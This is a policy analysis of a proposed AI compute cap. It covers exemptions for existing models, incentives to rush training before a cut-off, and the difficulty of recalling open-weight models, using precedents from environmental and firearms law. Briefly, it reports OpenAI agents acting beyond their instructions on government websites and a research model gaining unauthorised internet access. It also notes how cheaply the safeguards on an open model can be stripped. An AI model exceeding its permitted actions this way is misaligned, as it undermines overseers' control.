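Regulators enforcing a compute cap would face the same choice between blocking useful corrections and letting owners keep exempt models competitive for years. Unlike New Source Review, MIRI's limit on post-training gives inspectors something to count. But the limit applies only to the amount of computation, and a safety correction may take as much computation as an improvement in the model's hacking ability.

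### How long would an exempt model last?

Under a compute cap, almost every term in Stavins's model would favour keeping an exempt model longer. The cost of a new machine, M, becomes irrelevant because nobody may train a replacement of the same size. NR rises if customers still want the ability that only exempt models have. C(t) need not rise much because the weights do not wear out, although the owner has to keep the model working on new chips and its knowledge becomes dated.

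Developers usually retire a model because they have a better one. A cap would largely remove that reason by forbidding larger successors. Similarly, if Congress had banned new gas plants just as they were about to replace coal, utilities would have had less reason to close their coal plants.

Developers could still overtake an exempt model by finding better ways to train small ones. The table shows when this might happen under a cap of 10^24 FLOP. It assumes that the compute needed to match a model falls by a factor of three each year after its release, a rate Scher and colleagues cite.

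| Exempt model | Training compute | Multiple of the cap | When a permitted model could match it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 2 × 10^25 FLOP | 20 | End of 2025 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | 4 × 10^24 FLOP | 4 | Spring 2026 |
| Grok 4 (July 2025) | 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 500 | Early 2031 |

On this trend, GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1 no longer have scarcity value, while Grok 4 would keep some until 2031. Epoch AI's best guess is a faster, tenfold yearly fall, in which case Grok 4 would lose its scarcity value in 2028. Limits on algorithm research, which MIRI also wants, would delay that date, perhaps indefinitely. A stricter agreement therefore makes the exemptions more valuable, as stricter rules for new boilers did in Heutel's simulations.

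Owners would also have a reason to use exempt models more. Bialek-Gregory and colleagues found a large increase in boiler use, of 1,150 hours, but a boiler can run for at most 8,760 hours a year, whereas an easily copied model has no such limit.

Whether longer use is harmful depends on what the owner would have used instead. An old boiler usually does more harm than its replacement would, but an exempt model may do less harm than the larger model that the cap prevents, in which case keeping it in use serves the cap's purpose. The clearest loss occurs when the cap prevents a safer successor, as it might have if it had taken effect after Mythos 5 but before Anthropic's newer models.

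### How can a model improve if its owner may hardly train it?

MIRI's post-training allowance is probably too small for ordinary fine-tuning to improve a model broadly. It ranges from 2.5% of the original training compute for DeepSeek-R1 to 0.02% for Grok 4. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) estimates that fine-tuning has a statistically significant effect on general performance, of about 2%, once it uses 14.4% of the original training compute. MIRI's allowance is less than 10% of that compute for any model above 10^24 FLOP.

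Improving a narrow ability takes less compute than improving a model overall. Pistillo and Villalobos show that Minerva, a language model Google fine-tuned on mathematics, made substantial gains with less than 10% of the original compute. Their evidence comes from older models, and developers have since made much more use of reinforcement learning, so the 14.4% figure may understate what a small compute allowance can now achieve. A post-training limit is therefore better at stopping an owner from improving a model at everything than from improving it at one dangerous task.

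The limit also lets developers distill an exempt model into a smaller one that stays under the cap. Pistillo and Villalobos recommend that regulators assume such reuse can cut training compute by up to about a factor of ten. At that rate, a new model trained with 10^24 FLOP could be as capable as one trained with 10^25 FLOP without distillation. Exempting the larger model would then weaken the cap on new models too.

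Aguirre would close this gap by counting a teacher's training compute toward the total for any model distilled from it. Under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, this would rule out any student of an exempt model, because the teacher's compute alone would exceed the limit. Under Aguirre's cap of 10^27 FLOP, a student of Grok 4 would start at 5 × 10^26 and have half the allowance left. The rule would be harder to enforce than a count of chips and hours, because inspectors would have to know where the training data came from. A developer could mix a teacher's answers into a large body of ordinary text, and some chatbot output is already on the public web.

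An owner can also get better answers without changing the weights by using more compute on each answer. A model may try a problem many times and choose the best attempt, or reason for longer before answering. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, using 100 to 1,000 times the usual amount of inference can make up for about 100 times less training compute. For mathematics and coding, they estimate that 100,000 to 1,000,000 times more inference can make up for 1,000 to 10,000 times less training compute. This works only within certain limits, and it is expensive, since a one-dollar task would cost at least $100. Few customers would pay that for routine work, but a government or a criminal group with one important target might.

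Better software around a model can also improve its performance. On the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard set-up and 100% with one adapted for OpenAI's models. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) quotes both results, which the test's maker, ARC Prize, verified. The change of set-up involved no training, so a limit on post-training would not have applied. Someone deciding whether the model is safe to leave in service needs to know what its users can get it to do, even if the model had the ability all along and the standard set-up failed to bring it out.

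These methods also improve the permitted models, so they don't necessarily keep an exempt model ahead. But because of them, a model that passed its safety tests on the cut-off date could fail the same tests two years later, even though its weights haven't changed.

### Expiry dates, phase-downs and retesting

The simplest way to stop an exemption from lasting indefinitely is to set an end date. In 1998 Senator Patrick Leahy introduced a bill that would have required existing power plants to meet the New Source Review standards within ten years. A similar deadline for a model above the cap would mean withdrawing it.

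If Grok 4's exemption ended in 2031, customers would lose little and withdrawal would remove little danger, because permitted models might be just as capable by then. An earlier date would do more for safety, but customers would lose more. An expiry date would still have one political advantage over an open-ended exemption, because owners who wanted to keep their models would have to persuade governments to act rather than to do nothing.

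Owners of exempted models might succeed in keeping them past their expiry dates. In 2024 the EPA set greenhouse gas limits for existing coal plants, decades after Congress had exempted most of them from the original rules. In September 2026 it repealed those limits, along with most of the other 2024 standards. EPA (2026) estimates that the repeal will save up to $310 billion and says the 2024 standards would have closed many plants early. The owner of a scarce model could make a similar argument as its expiry date approached.

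A phase-down would tighten the conditions gradually. Potts (2019) proposes that certain exempt power plants install the best available pollution controls over time. A model's owner could similarly improve safeguards, such as checks on customers' identities, but cannot change the size of the model. A government could instead reduce how much people use the model year by year.

The sulphur dioxide market that Congress created in 1990 suggests a way to do this. The law limited total emissions and gave existing plants free allowances, which their owners could trade. Bialek and colleagues explain that each plant's allowances were based on the fuel it had burned between 1985 and 1987, and that the owner kept receiving them even after closing the plant. A treaty could likewise set a shrinking total for inference on exempt models and let an owner keep its share after retiring one, to use on another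 exempt model or to sell. This would remove much of the incentive to keep an old model running only to preserve its privileges. But inspectors would have to measure how much each model was used, and Scher and colleagues expect inference to be harder to monitor than training.

A direct payment would also encourage owners to retire old assets. Gruenspecht calculated that a $250 bounty for scrapping 15-year-old cars would have reduced emissions more than the standards for new cars did. If the government paid an owner to delete a model, it would need some assurance that the owner had not kept another copy.

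Periodic retesting is the most direct way to deal with improvement in exempt models. A regulator would test each model at fixed intervals and could restrict or withdraw it if it had become too dangerous. Stavins notes that owners of older cars have no incentive to maintain their pollution controls without inspections, and the same could be true of safeguards on a model that its owner no longer develops. Regular tests would also make it less important to define a major modification, because the regulator would test the model whether or not its owner admitted to changing it.

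MIRI's draft would need an amendment to allow tests of unchanged models, and the usual weaknesses of testing would remain. Testers would also need the best software available at the time and a large budget for inference. On ARC-AGI-3, testers using only the standard set-up would have recorded 70.3% for a model that could score 100% with a different set-up.

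## Would a coming cap set off a race to train before it?

A developer that expects a cap has a reason to finish another large model before the cut-off date, because the cap would make exempt models scarce. If enough developers did this, there would be more large models when the cap took effect than if nobody had proposed it.

### When rushing pays

A developer gains from rushing if

p × V > C

Here p is the chance that the model will be exempt, V is the value of the exemption, and C is the extra cost of training early, such as paying more for chips at short notice or using worse methods than would be available later. C excludes what the developer would have spent on the model anyway.

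In an invented example, a company thinks there is a 60% chance that a cap will take effect, a 90% chance that it can finish a model in time and an 80% chance that the rules will exempt the model. Multiplying these gives about a 43% chance that rushing will secure an exemption the company needs. If the exemption is worth $4 billion, the expected benefit is about $1.7 billion, so rushing is worth the extra $1 billion that training early costs.

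If negotiators set the cut-off at a date that has already passed, a model that the company has not yet trained cannot qualify, so p falls to zero and the extra $1 billion would buy nothing. The date can deter rushing even if the company isn't certain it will hold, because with these numbers rushing loses money on average once p drops below C/V, or 25%. If the company thought it had a one-in-three chance of getting the date moved, p would be 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.33, or about 18%, and it would still do better to wait. An earlier date is least reliable for the most valuable models. If the exemption were worth $10 billion, the break-even point would be 10%, and the company would rush.

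A full rollback also brings p to zero, and needs no cut-off date, because it exempts no models. An exemption that expires after two years lowers V but doesn't change p. So the choice between keeping and withdrawing models trained before the cap affects how many of them get trained.

For a government, V also includes the military and economic advantage of having a model that other countries are no longer allowed to build. Governments also negotiate the text, so they have more influence over p than a company does.

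### How much training fits into the time left?

Chips limit how far a rush can go. The time a training run needs is

days = FLOP / (chips × FLOP per second × utilisation × 86,400)

An H100 chip is rated at about 10^15 FLOP per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. If a training run achieves 40% of that speed in practice, 100,000 H100s produce about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP a day, or 4 × 10^26 in 120 days. That is slightly less than Epoch AI's estimate of the compute used to train Grok 4.

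The last column of the table is for a hypothetical site with the computing power of a million H100s, roughly that of a gigawatt-scale data centre.

| Size of the run | 100,000 H100s | Equivalent of 1,000,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 7 hours | 42 minutes |
| 10^25 FLOP | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10^26 FLOP | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10^27 FLOP | 289 days | 29 days |

Real projects take longer because developers have to prepare data, try out designs on small models and restart after failures, and they need many of their chips to serve customers. But a treaty usually takes years to negotiate, so developers would rarely run out of time to train a model above the cap before it took effect. Even the 60 days between the second ratification of Miotti's treaty and its entry into force would be enough for a run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP on the smaller site, which is 200 times the treaty's cap.

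Total computation is also limited. In 120 days the smaller site could train one model of 4 × 10^26 FLOP or about forty of 10^25, but not both. A rush would mostly move chips from experiments and serving customers to large training runs. Customers would notice some of this shift, so a very large rush would be hard to hide.

### Rushes before other deadlines

The clearest precedent is the US ban on certain semi-automatic firearms, which Congress passed in September 1994. It exempted weapons and large magazines made before it took effect. Roth and Koper (1999), in *Impacts of the 1994 Assault Weapons Ban*, found that manufacturers made about 204,000 of the main banned models in 1994, up from an average of about 91,000 a year over the previous five years.

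Prices of these weapons rose by around half before the ban, then fell back to roughly their earlier level because the manufacturers' rush had left plenty of exempt weapons for sale. The rush therefore reduced V in the inequality. The same could happen with AI models if five companies each finished one of similar ability, though this would help buyers more than it would serve the cap's purpose.

The exempt magazines caused a more lasting problem. Koper's 2004 evaluation estimated that Americans owned about 25 million guns with large magazines when the ban began. Importers then brought in almost 5 million more magazines made abroad before the cut-off. Koper thought this stock was probably why criminals' use of large magazines had not fallen. Congress had exempted items made before the cut-off even if they were still abroad, so the American stock could keep growing after the ban. A compute cap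 would have the same gap if a member country let its companies import exempt models from countries outside the agreement.

Truck operators also bought early to avoid the 2007 US emission standards, which made new diesel engines more expensive. Dealers sold about 284,000 of the heaviest class of trucks in 2006 and about 151,000 in 2007, though weakening freight explains part of the fall. *Anticipation and Environmental Regulation* (Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins, 2018) found a spike in sales just before the standards and a slump of similar size just after. This means most early buyers were bringing forward a purchase they would have made anyway, which limited the damage. Under a compute cap, developers couldn't train the same model later, so each model trained in a rush would add to the number of models above the cap.

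No comparable rush came before the truck standards next tightened, in 2010. Operators bought only about 95,000 trucks in 2009 because a recession had left them with more than they needed. A deadline does not cause a rush if buyers do not want the product or cannot pay for it, but AI developers in late 2026 want to train large models and have the money to do so.

If a cap exempted any training run that had already begun, a developer could start several runs on the last day before the cap and finish them later. Shipowners responded in this way to stricter limits on nitrogen oxide emissions in North American waters, which apply to ships whose keels were laid on or after 1 January 2016. International rules treat a ship as begun once a yard has assembled 50 tonnes of it, or 1% of its structural material if that is less. Owners therefore had yards lay keels before the deadline and finish the ships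 years later.

Governments also rush to act before a limit takes effect. On 22 August 1958 President Eisenhower offered to suspend American nuclear tests from 31 October if the Soviet Union did the same. The United States carried out 37 tests between 12 September and 30 October, some of them very small. American tests rose from 32 in 1957 to 77 in 1958, and Soviet tests from 16 to 34. Some of these tests would have gone ahead anyway, but the ten weeks' notice gave both sides a reason to hurry. The moratorium held for almost three years.

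### What the laboratories did in 2026

AI companies spent much of 2026 slowing down, or saying that they wanted to. On the face of it, this is evidence against a race.

Anthropic and OpenAI had been wary of slowing down alone. Anthropic once promised to pause training if its models became too capable for it to control, but Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) notes that it dropped the promise in February, citing the problem of pausing alone. In June, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Anthropic said it would be good for the world to have the option of a pause. A day earlier, OpenAI had argued that democratic governments should set the rules and that no single laboratory should decide the pace.

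OpenAI then paused training twice. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week halt to reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, after the Hugging Face incident. As of 18 August, OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, while smaller runs continued. OpenAI wrote that the new security requirements had caused "great cost and delays". Monitoring alone used about a fifth as much compute as the inference it covered.

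The second pause began on 25 September. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reports that it came hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had acted beyond their instructions on US government websites. An internal research model had also gained limited access to the internet that month. OpenAI promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and said it expected to pause again. Three days later it held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Its head of safety systems told Beaumont, in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026), that this was because the model "didn't quite meet the bar". OpenAI had resumed training by 24 October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). AISI published its tests of the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 1 December.

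Between these two pauses, on 12 September, Amodei published an essay calling for a slowdown. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest laboratories (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX) had backed a slower pace within nine hours.

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a second essay, in which Amodei announced a later delay at Anthropic itself. He wrote on 30 November that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted to improve the security of its weights and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably the model behaves as its developers intend. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. A commenter under the post asked whether Anthropic had just finished one round of pretraining and would have moved its chips to post-training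 anyway. People outside the company can't easily rule that out.

None of this tests how developers behave when they expect a cap. Developers would rush only if a cap seemed likely, its cut-off date had not yet passed and it exempted models finished by then. The companies faced none of these conditions. President Trump opposed a slowdown, and Olson (2026), in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, judged that distrust of the AI companies made quick regulation unlikely. With p close to zero, the inequality predicts no rush, so we learn very little from the lack of one.

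The pauses are better evidence of how much delay matters to developers. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company that values six weeks that highly would presumably place far more value on being the last allowed to train a larger model. The pauses also show that developers will accept some delay for safety, but the three lasted two weeks, about four weeks and a planned six weeks, whereas a cap has no end date.

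In *People must remain in control of the future*, also dated 30 November, OpenAI's leaders call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI", but they also want limits on how far superintelligence exceeds people's abilities.

### Was the slowdown strategic?

Critics suspected that the companies wanted a slowdown for commercial reasons. Olson reports that David Sacks, a technology adviser to Trump, and the investor Bill Gurley argued that a slowdown arranged by the leading laboratories could preserve their lead. Berkowitz quotes the venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya as saying that Amodei was arguing for ending open-source AI and concentrating power in Anthropic. Sacks told the companies to go ahead and slow down, but to stop asking for anything in return (Constantin (2026), *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*).

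A company that trains less also saves money while its existing products keep bringing in revenue, as 정 (2026) points out in *'개발 속도 조절' 주장하지만 속셈은 복잡한 美 AI기업들*, an article for a Korean news site. That would help a company about to sell shares to the public. In September Anthropic was expected to seek $100 billion at a valuation of $2 trillion. OpenAI said it was delaying its own share sale for safety reasons, but the New York Times had reported in June that the company was already considering a delay because of its valuation.

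OpenAI was also short of chips, and chips that are not training a model can serve customers. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that the company stopped taking new subscribers for its $200 ChatGPT plan at about the time Altman was discussing a joint pause with his staff.

These motives are compatible with real concern about safety. The investor Gavin Baker thought Amodei was surely sincere and that his proposals would also benefit Amodei's company. OpenAI's pauses followed specific security failures, and commercial motives alone don't explain that very well.

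The claim about freezing a lead is the important part of the criticism for a cap, because grandfathering would do that. Amodei has similarly likened a speed limit on AI to Cold War treaties that capped missiles "while preserving each country's deterrent" (ABC News, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, 2026). Countries that already had missiles kept them. A developer's willingness to accept a cut-off date that excludes its own newest model from grandfathering would be a better test of its motives than its support for a slowdown. In September, Amodei proposed outside evaluators, common standards among companies in democratic countries, and cooperation with authoritarian governments (Cheng, *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, 2026). None of these three steps would settle what happens to models already trained.

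### Choosing a cut-off date

Negotiators have several ways to prevent a rush, and each leaves a different gap.

| Measure | How it reduces the incentive | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Back-dated cut-off | A model finished after the date cannot be exempt | Developers may expect the date to move |
| Standstill during negotiations | Nobody may start or continue a run above the proposed cap | Governments must agree to it before they agree on the treaty |
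| Registration of runs under way | A model that is missing from the register cannot be exempt | Developers can start runs just before the register closes |
| No exemption for unreleased models | Training a model and keeping it internal earns nothing | A future date would encourage hasty releases |

The simplest back-dated cut-off is the day governments announce that they are negotiating a cap. They would have to announce the proposed ceiling at the same time, so that developers can tell which runs will count. Keeping to the date is harder. The EU has already moved the cut-off for older high-risk systems by 16 months or more, so a developer may reasonably bet on another postponement. A long negotiation adds to the pressure to move the date, because the number of companies with a newly trained model to protect grows every year. At the Washington naval conference, Japan saved the battleship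 Mutsu by insisting that it was already complete.

A standstill would deal with this by keeping the new models from being trained. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that the US government could impose a temporary pause on American companies almost at once, covering internal models as well as released ones. One way to enforce it is to require companies to use all their compute to serve outside customers, which auditors could check more easily than the purpose of each training run.

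Their milder option would reserve perhaps 70% of a company's compute for outside customers and 25% for safety research whose code and results the company must publish, leaving 5% for everything else. For a company with 100,000 H100s, 5% still amounts to about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 120 days, so this option would not stop a rush to train models before a cap of 10^24 FLOP. It would do better with a cap of 10^26 FLOP.

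A standstill that binds only American companies would leave others free to train. Lifland and colleagues reply that it would slow Chinese developers too, because they would have weaker American models to distil and less to steal. That is plausible, but the standstill would not stop a Chinese company from using its own chips to finish a large run before the treaty's cut-off. Preventing that would require a back-dated cut-off in the treaty itself. The nuclear test moratorium of 1958 also suggests that any standstill should start on the day it is announced.

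Registration is useful mainly for runs already under way on the cut-off date. The owner could stop the run, save the partly trained model and give the authorities a cryptographic hash of the file, a short code that anyone with the weights can compute but that reveals nothing about them. The hash would later show that the file existed on that date and had not changed since. Negotiators would still have to decide whether such a model may be used. Allowing its use but not further training would fit the rest of MIRI's draft, and would prevent developers from copying the shipyards' trick of counting a ship from its first 50 tonnes.

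The outside evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit could help check the register. Under Amodei's plan, they would have offices, badges and company laptops, so they could see which runs were in progress.

If only models released before the cut-off were exempt, inspectors wouldn't have to verify when a laboratory finished a model that nobody outside has seen. This rule works well with a past cut-off, because a company can't go back and release a model earlier. With a future cut-off, it would encourage hasty releases, as would a copy of the EU's rule for general-purpose models. OpenAI, for example, held back GPT-6.1 Astra for safety reasons, and might have found that harder if the delay had meant losing an exemption.

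Governments could also reduce V by limiting how soon companies can use a new model for AI research. Lifland and colleagues suggest a wait of perhaps nine months after training ends. A model rushed out before a cap would then be no help in developing better methods during those months. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a much shorter wait, too short to change a decision about whether to rush. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, it will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve later ones.

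A back-dated cut-off with a register of unfinished runs seems the best basic design, because it doesn't require anyone to agree beforehand to stop training. A standstill is worth adding if the main governments will accept one.

### Retroactive law and secret runs

A developer could object that a back-dated cut-off punishes it for something that was legal at the time. It would have a strong case if the law imposed fines or prison for having trained the model, since the US Constitution and many other legal systems forbid retroactive criminal laws. But the law could instead deny permission to use the model from now on, without penalising past training.

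American courts give legislators more room to make laws retroactive in civil matters. In *United States v. Carlton* (1994), an estate had bought shares specifically to claim a new tax deduction, then lost the benefit when Congress narrowed the deduction with effect from its original enactment, about a year earlier. The Supreme Court upheld the change, partly because the retroactive period was short and Congress had acted promptly to correct a mistake. A cut-off set at the opening of negotiations would be easier to defend because developers would have had public warning, but harder to defend if the negotiations then took five years.

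International law offers limited help in the meantime. Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties bars a state that has signed a treaty but not yet ratified it from defeating the treaty's purpose. A government that sponsored a crash training programme after signing might break this rule, but the rule doesn't bind companies or apply before signature.

The other objection is that developers would train in secret and claim an earlier date. A register would require the owner to prove the date, because a model without a hash from the right date would not be exempt. The owner could still use the model secretly inside the company. Secret training would be easier under a low cap. A thousand H100s can reach 10^24 FLOP in 29 days, and they would cost about $31 million at the price Scher and colleagues give. Reaching 10^26 FLOP in the same time would take 100,000 chips and about $3 billion,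 along with a power supply and a workforce that are much harder to conceal. A cut-off date under a low cap therefore needs registers of both chips and models.

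## Can open-weight models be recalled after release?

Nobody can reliably recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. The developer doesn't know who has the weights, and anyone who has them can make a perfect copy. Governments could make the model harder to find and legally risky for companies to use. That would end much of its use, but people determined to keep the model could still do so.

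### How released weights spread

Meta lost control of its first LLaMA models within days. In February 2023 the company offered the weights to researchers who applied for access, and on 3 March someone posted a download link on the forum 4chan. About a week later, a programmer released software that could run compressed versions of the models on a laptop. By 13 March, Stanford researchers had fine-tuned the smallest model into a chatbot called Alpaca.

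Meta sent takedown notices, and the software-hosting site GitHub removed a popular script for downloading the weights. But the link on 4chan was a torrent, which lets people copy a file directly from one another's computers, so Meta had no central host to send a notice to.

Models also change as they spread. Users compress them by storing each parameter with fewer bits, fine-tune them for new tasks, or merge several into one. Users also distil models into smaller ones that contain none of the original weights. DeepSeek itself published six such models, which it made by training versions of Qwen and Llama on R1's outputs. Whoever ordered R1's deletion would have to specify whether the order covered those six.

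Each of these changes produces a new file with a new hash, so a filter that looks for exact copies would miss it. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly, so inspectors could catch many fine-tuned versions by comparing their weights with the original's, but they would first need a copy of the file.

Alibaba's Qwen family has probably spread the furthest. Hugging Face counted more than 3 billion Qwen downloads in six months, against 418 million for Google's open models, according to a Chinese state newspaper (Zhang, 2026, *Alibaba’s open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google to claim top spot*). Hugging Face also counts over 170,000 models built on Qwen (凤凰网, 2026, *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI*), while Alibaba's team claims more than 300,000. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu, had about 410,000 downloads within days of its release on 4 September 2026 (Interconnects,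 *Artifacts Hub*).

Download counts are a poor measure of how many people have a model. Automated systems may fetch the same file repeatedly, and a single download can supply a whole company.

The table shows which well-known open models a cap would cover. For models without a published estimate of training compute, it uses the standard approximation of 6 × parameters × training tokens, counting only the parameters the model uses for each token.

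| Open-weight model | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Above 10^24? | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B (2023) | 5.5 × 10^23 | No | No |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3 × 10^24 | Yes | No |
| Kimi K2 | 3 × 10^24 | Yes | No |
| gpt-oss-120B | 5 × 10^24 | Yes | No |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 6 × 10^24, if Alibaba used as much text as for Qwen3 | Yes | No |
| GLM-5 | 7 × 10^24 | Yes | No |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 4 × 10^25 | Yes | Yes |

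None of these comes near 10^26 FLOP, let alone Aguirre's cap of 10^27, so recall is mainly a problem under the low caps that MIRI and Miotti propose. A low cap also covers some models small enough to fit on a good gaming graphics card, such as Qwen3.8-27B, which takes up about 14 GB at 4 bits per parameter.

### Running a trillion-parameter model on eight chips

The largest open models need more hardware, but less than one might expect. The memory needed to store a model is

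gigabytes = parameters in billions × bits per parameter ÷ 8

A model with a trillion parameters takes 2,000 GB at 16 bits per parameter and 500 GB at 4 bits. At 4 bits, it fits on eight 80 GB chips, such as H100s, which hold 640 GB in total. MIRI's draft allows anyone to keep twice that many chips without monitoring. At the 2025 price that Scher and colleagues give, the eight chips would cost about $250,000. A server containing them draws about 10 kilowatts, roughly as much as an electric shower, so neither satellites nor electricity bills would reveal it.

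Real models are slightly larger. Kimi K2 Thinking, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in November 2025, has a trillion parameters. Most are stored in 4 bits, but some use more, so the model's files take up about 594 GB. That leaves 46 GB of memory free on eight chips.

The model needs some of that space to keep track of each conversation. With Kimi K2's design, this takes about 70 kilobytes per token, so a conversation of 100,000 tokens, about the length of a novel, uses 7 GB. Eight chips could handle perhaps five such conversations at once, which is plenty for one person or a small criminal group. A service with 10,000 simultaneous users, each with a conversation of 10,000 tokens, would need 7,000 GB for the conversations alone, or another 88 chips. It would need still more chips to answer everyone quickly.

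A limit of 16 H100s thus prevents people from serving a model to the masses unmonitored, but not from using one privately. The limit is also looser than it sounds for anyone who only wants to run a model, because Scher and colleagues define it by computing speed, not memory. They reason that memory matters less in training, which is what they want to prevent. Nvidia's H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, has 96 GB of memory but only about 15% of the H100's speed. About 107 H20s would stay within the limit, with more than 10,000 GB of memory in total.

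That difference would matter for the largest open models. Chinese developers released an open model with 2.78 trillion parameters in the first seven months of 2026, according to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026). At 4 bits, its weights would take up 1,390 GB, which is slightly more than 16 H100s can hold but would fit on the H20s. A government that wanted to control the use of open models would need a second limit based on memory.

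### Where can governments apply pressure?

Hosting sites are the obvious place to start a recall, because downloads are concentrated in a few models. According to Hugging Face figures reported by 华尔街见闻, 1.5% of the models on the site account for 99.2% of all downloads. Models with more than 100 billion parameters account for only 1%. Removing a few hundred files would stop most casual users from finding the largest models.

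People who have copies of a withdrawn model can upload it again. In April 2024, Microsoft researchers published a model called WizardLM-2, then withdrew it within about a day because they had skipped a required toxicity test. Users who had already copied the model re-uploaded it to Hugging Face. In August 2024, the company Runway deleted its copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5, a popular image generator, from the same site, but a mirror soon replaced it.

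Both models' licences allowed redistribution, so their publishers had little legal basis for demanding that the copies come down. A government order would be stronger, but only where the host had to obey it. An American order would not bind ModelScope, a site run by Alibaba where Chinese developers also publish.

App stores have even less control over released weights. In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, and the app disappeared from Italian app stores. South Korea suspended new downloads from February to April, but existing users could keep using the app. These measures restricted a service that sent personal data to China and did not affect the model's weights. Microsoft had begun offering DeepSeek's R1 model on its own cloud in the same week as the Italian order.

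Cloud providers could do more, because they own many of the chips needed to serve a model to many users. They could easily drop a model from their catalogues, but they would find it harder to stop a customer who rents a bare server and loads the weights privately, since they do not normally inspect what customers run. MIRI's draft could help by letting inspectors check what large clusters run. Operators may have to declare what their chips are doing, and inspectors can rerun some of the declared work and compare the results. If a rerun with a permitted model produced different results from the operator's, the inspectors would know that the operator had run something else.

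Large companies are likely to obey a ban because they have auditors and insurers, and assets to lose. However, they may not know which models they are running. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party investigated American companies' use of Chinese open models in a joint report published in November. They found that much of this use is hard to track, because people can adapt a model, rename it and build it into other products without saying where it came from. Most of the open models above 100 billion parameters that American organisations released in the first seven months of 2026 were adapted or converted Chinese models.

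The committees compare these models to equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which Congress spent $5 billion to replace. According to Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, they warn that removal would take several years and cost taxpayers billions. That estimate rests on the comparison with telecoms equipment, which workers had to take down from towers. The committees write only that replacing AI models "can take months of work". Finding the models may well take longer than replacing them.

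Procurement rules are the easiest way for governments to restrict a released model. Australia banned DeepSeek's products from government devices in February 2025, and the House committees recommend barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. Such rules need no new policing, since suppliers can certify what they use and lose the contract if they lie. They protect the government's own systems and encourage suppliers to drop the models elsewhere, but they don't restrict anyone who doesn't sell to the government.

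### Making possession a crime

Only a ban on possession would cover copies on private machines. The British government's Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in February 2025, includes such a ban for a narrow class of models. The bill makes it an offence to possess, make or supply an AI tool made or adapted to produce sexual images of children, punishable by up to five years in prison.

Police can't search every computer for such a tool, but they can bring the charge when they find one during another investigation, and the threat of prison discourages people from sharing tools openly. The offence is workable largely because almost nobody has a lawful reason to hold such a tool. Ministers later proposed an exception so that approved organisations could test whether models can produce these images. The law covers the specialised tool but not the general image generator it was made from, so anyone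 with suitable data could make the tool again.

By contrast, a ban on possessing any model above a compute cap would make offenders of researchers, companies and hobbyists who had downloaded one lawfully, most of whom would never have used it to do harm. Under Miotti's treaty, they might have only 60 days to delete it.

Senator Josh Hawley's bill of January 2025 comes closer to this. It would prohibit importing AI technology developed in China, with wilful violations punishable by up to 20 years in prison under penalties taken from export control law. Many commentators concluded that downloading DeepSeek's models could become a crime. But the bill would be a poor way to recall a model. Its import ban would begin 180 days after enactment, which would give people time to download what they wanted, and it does not clearly cover copying a model from an American server that already has it.

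A possession offence is therefore better suited to specific dangerous derivatives, such as a model fine-tuned to design pathogens, than to every model trained above a compute threshold. It would not stop a foreign government or a careful criminal, but it would let prosecutors bring charges before an attack took place.

### The dispute over open weights

MIRI treats release as irreversible and tries to limit what people can do with a model afterward. Its draft caps large modifications and keeps big clusters under inspection, but some dangerous modifications take little compute. The House Homeland Security Committee puts the cost of stripping the safeguards from Zhipu's latest model at a few thousand dollars of computing. If an H100 rents for $2.50 an hour, $5,000 buys 2,000 hours, or about 3 × 10^21 FLOP at 40% of the chip's rated speed. That is less than a third of the level at which MIRI's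 draft requires approval. The draft would stop someone from turning an old open model into a much stronger one, but not from making it comply with harmful requests.

Others would stop new releases. *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, describes a deal between the United States and China that would ban further advanced open-weight models. Developers would instead have to publish how they train their models.

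The project defends this choice in *Our response to Seb Krier on Plan A*, a reply to an AI policy researcher. It argues that people value open software mainly because they can check it for hidden flaws, and that training code and data are easier to check than weights, which are "an uninterpretable pile of numbers". Weights are also easier to abuse, because training a finished model to stop refusing requests takes far less compute than training a new one from published code.

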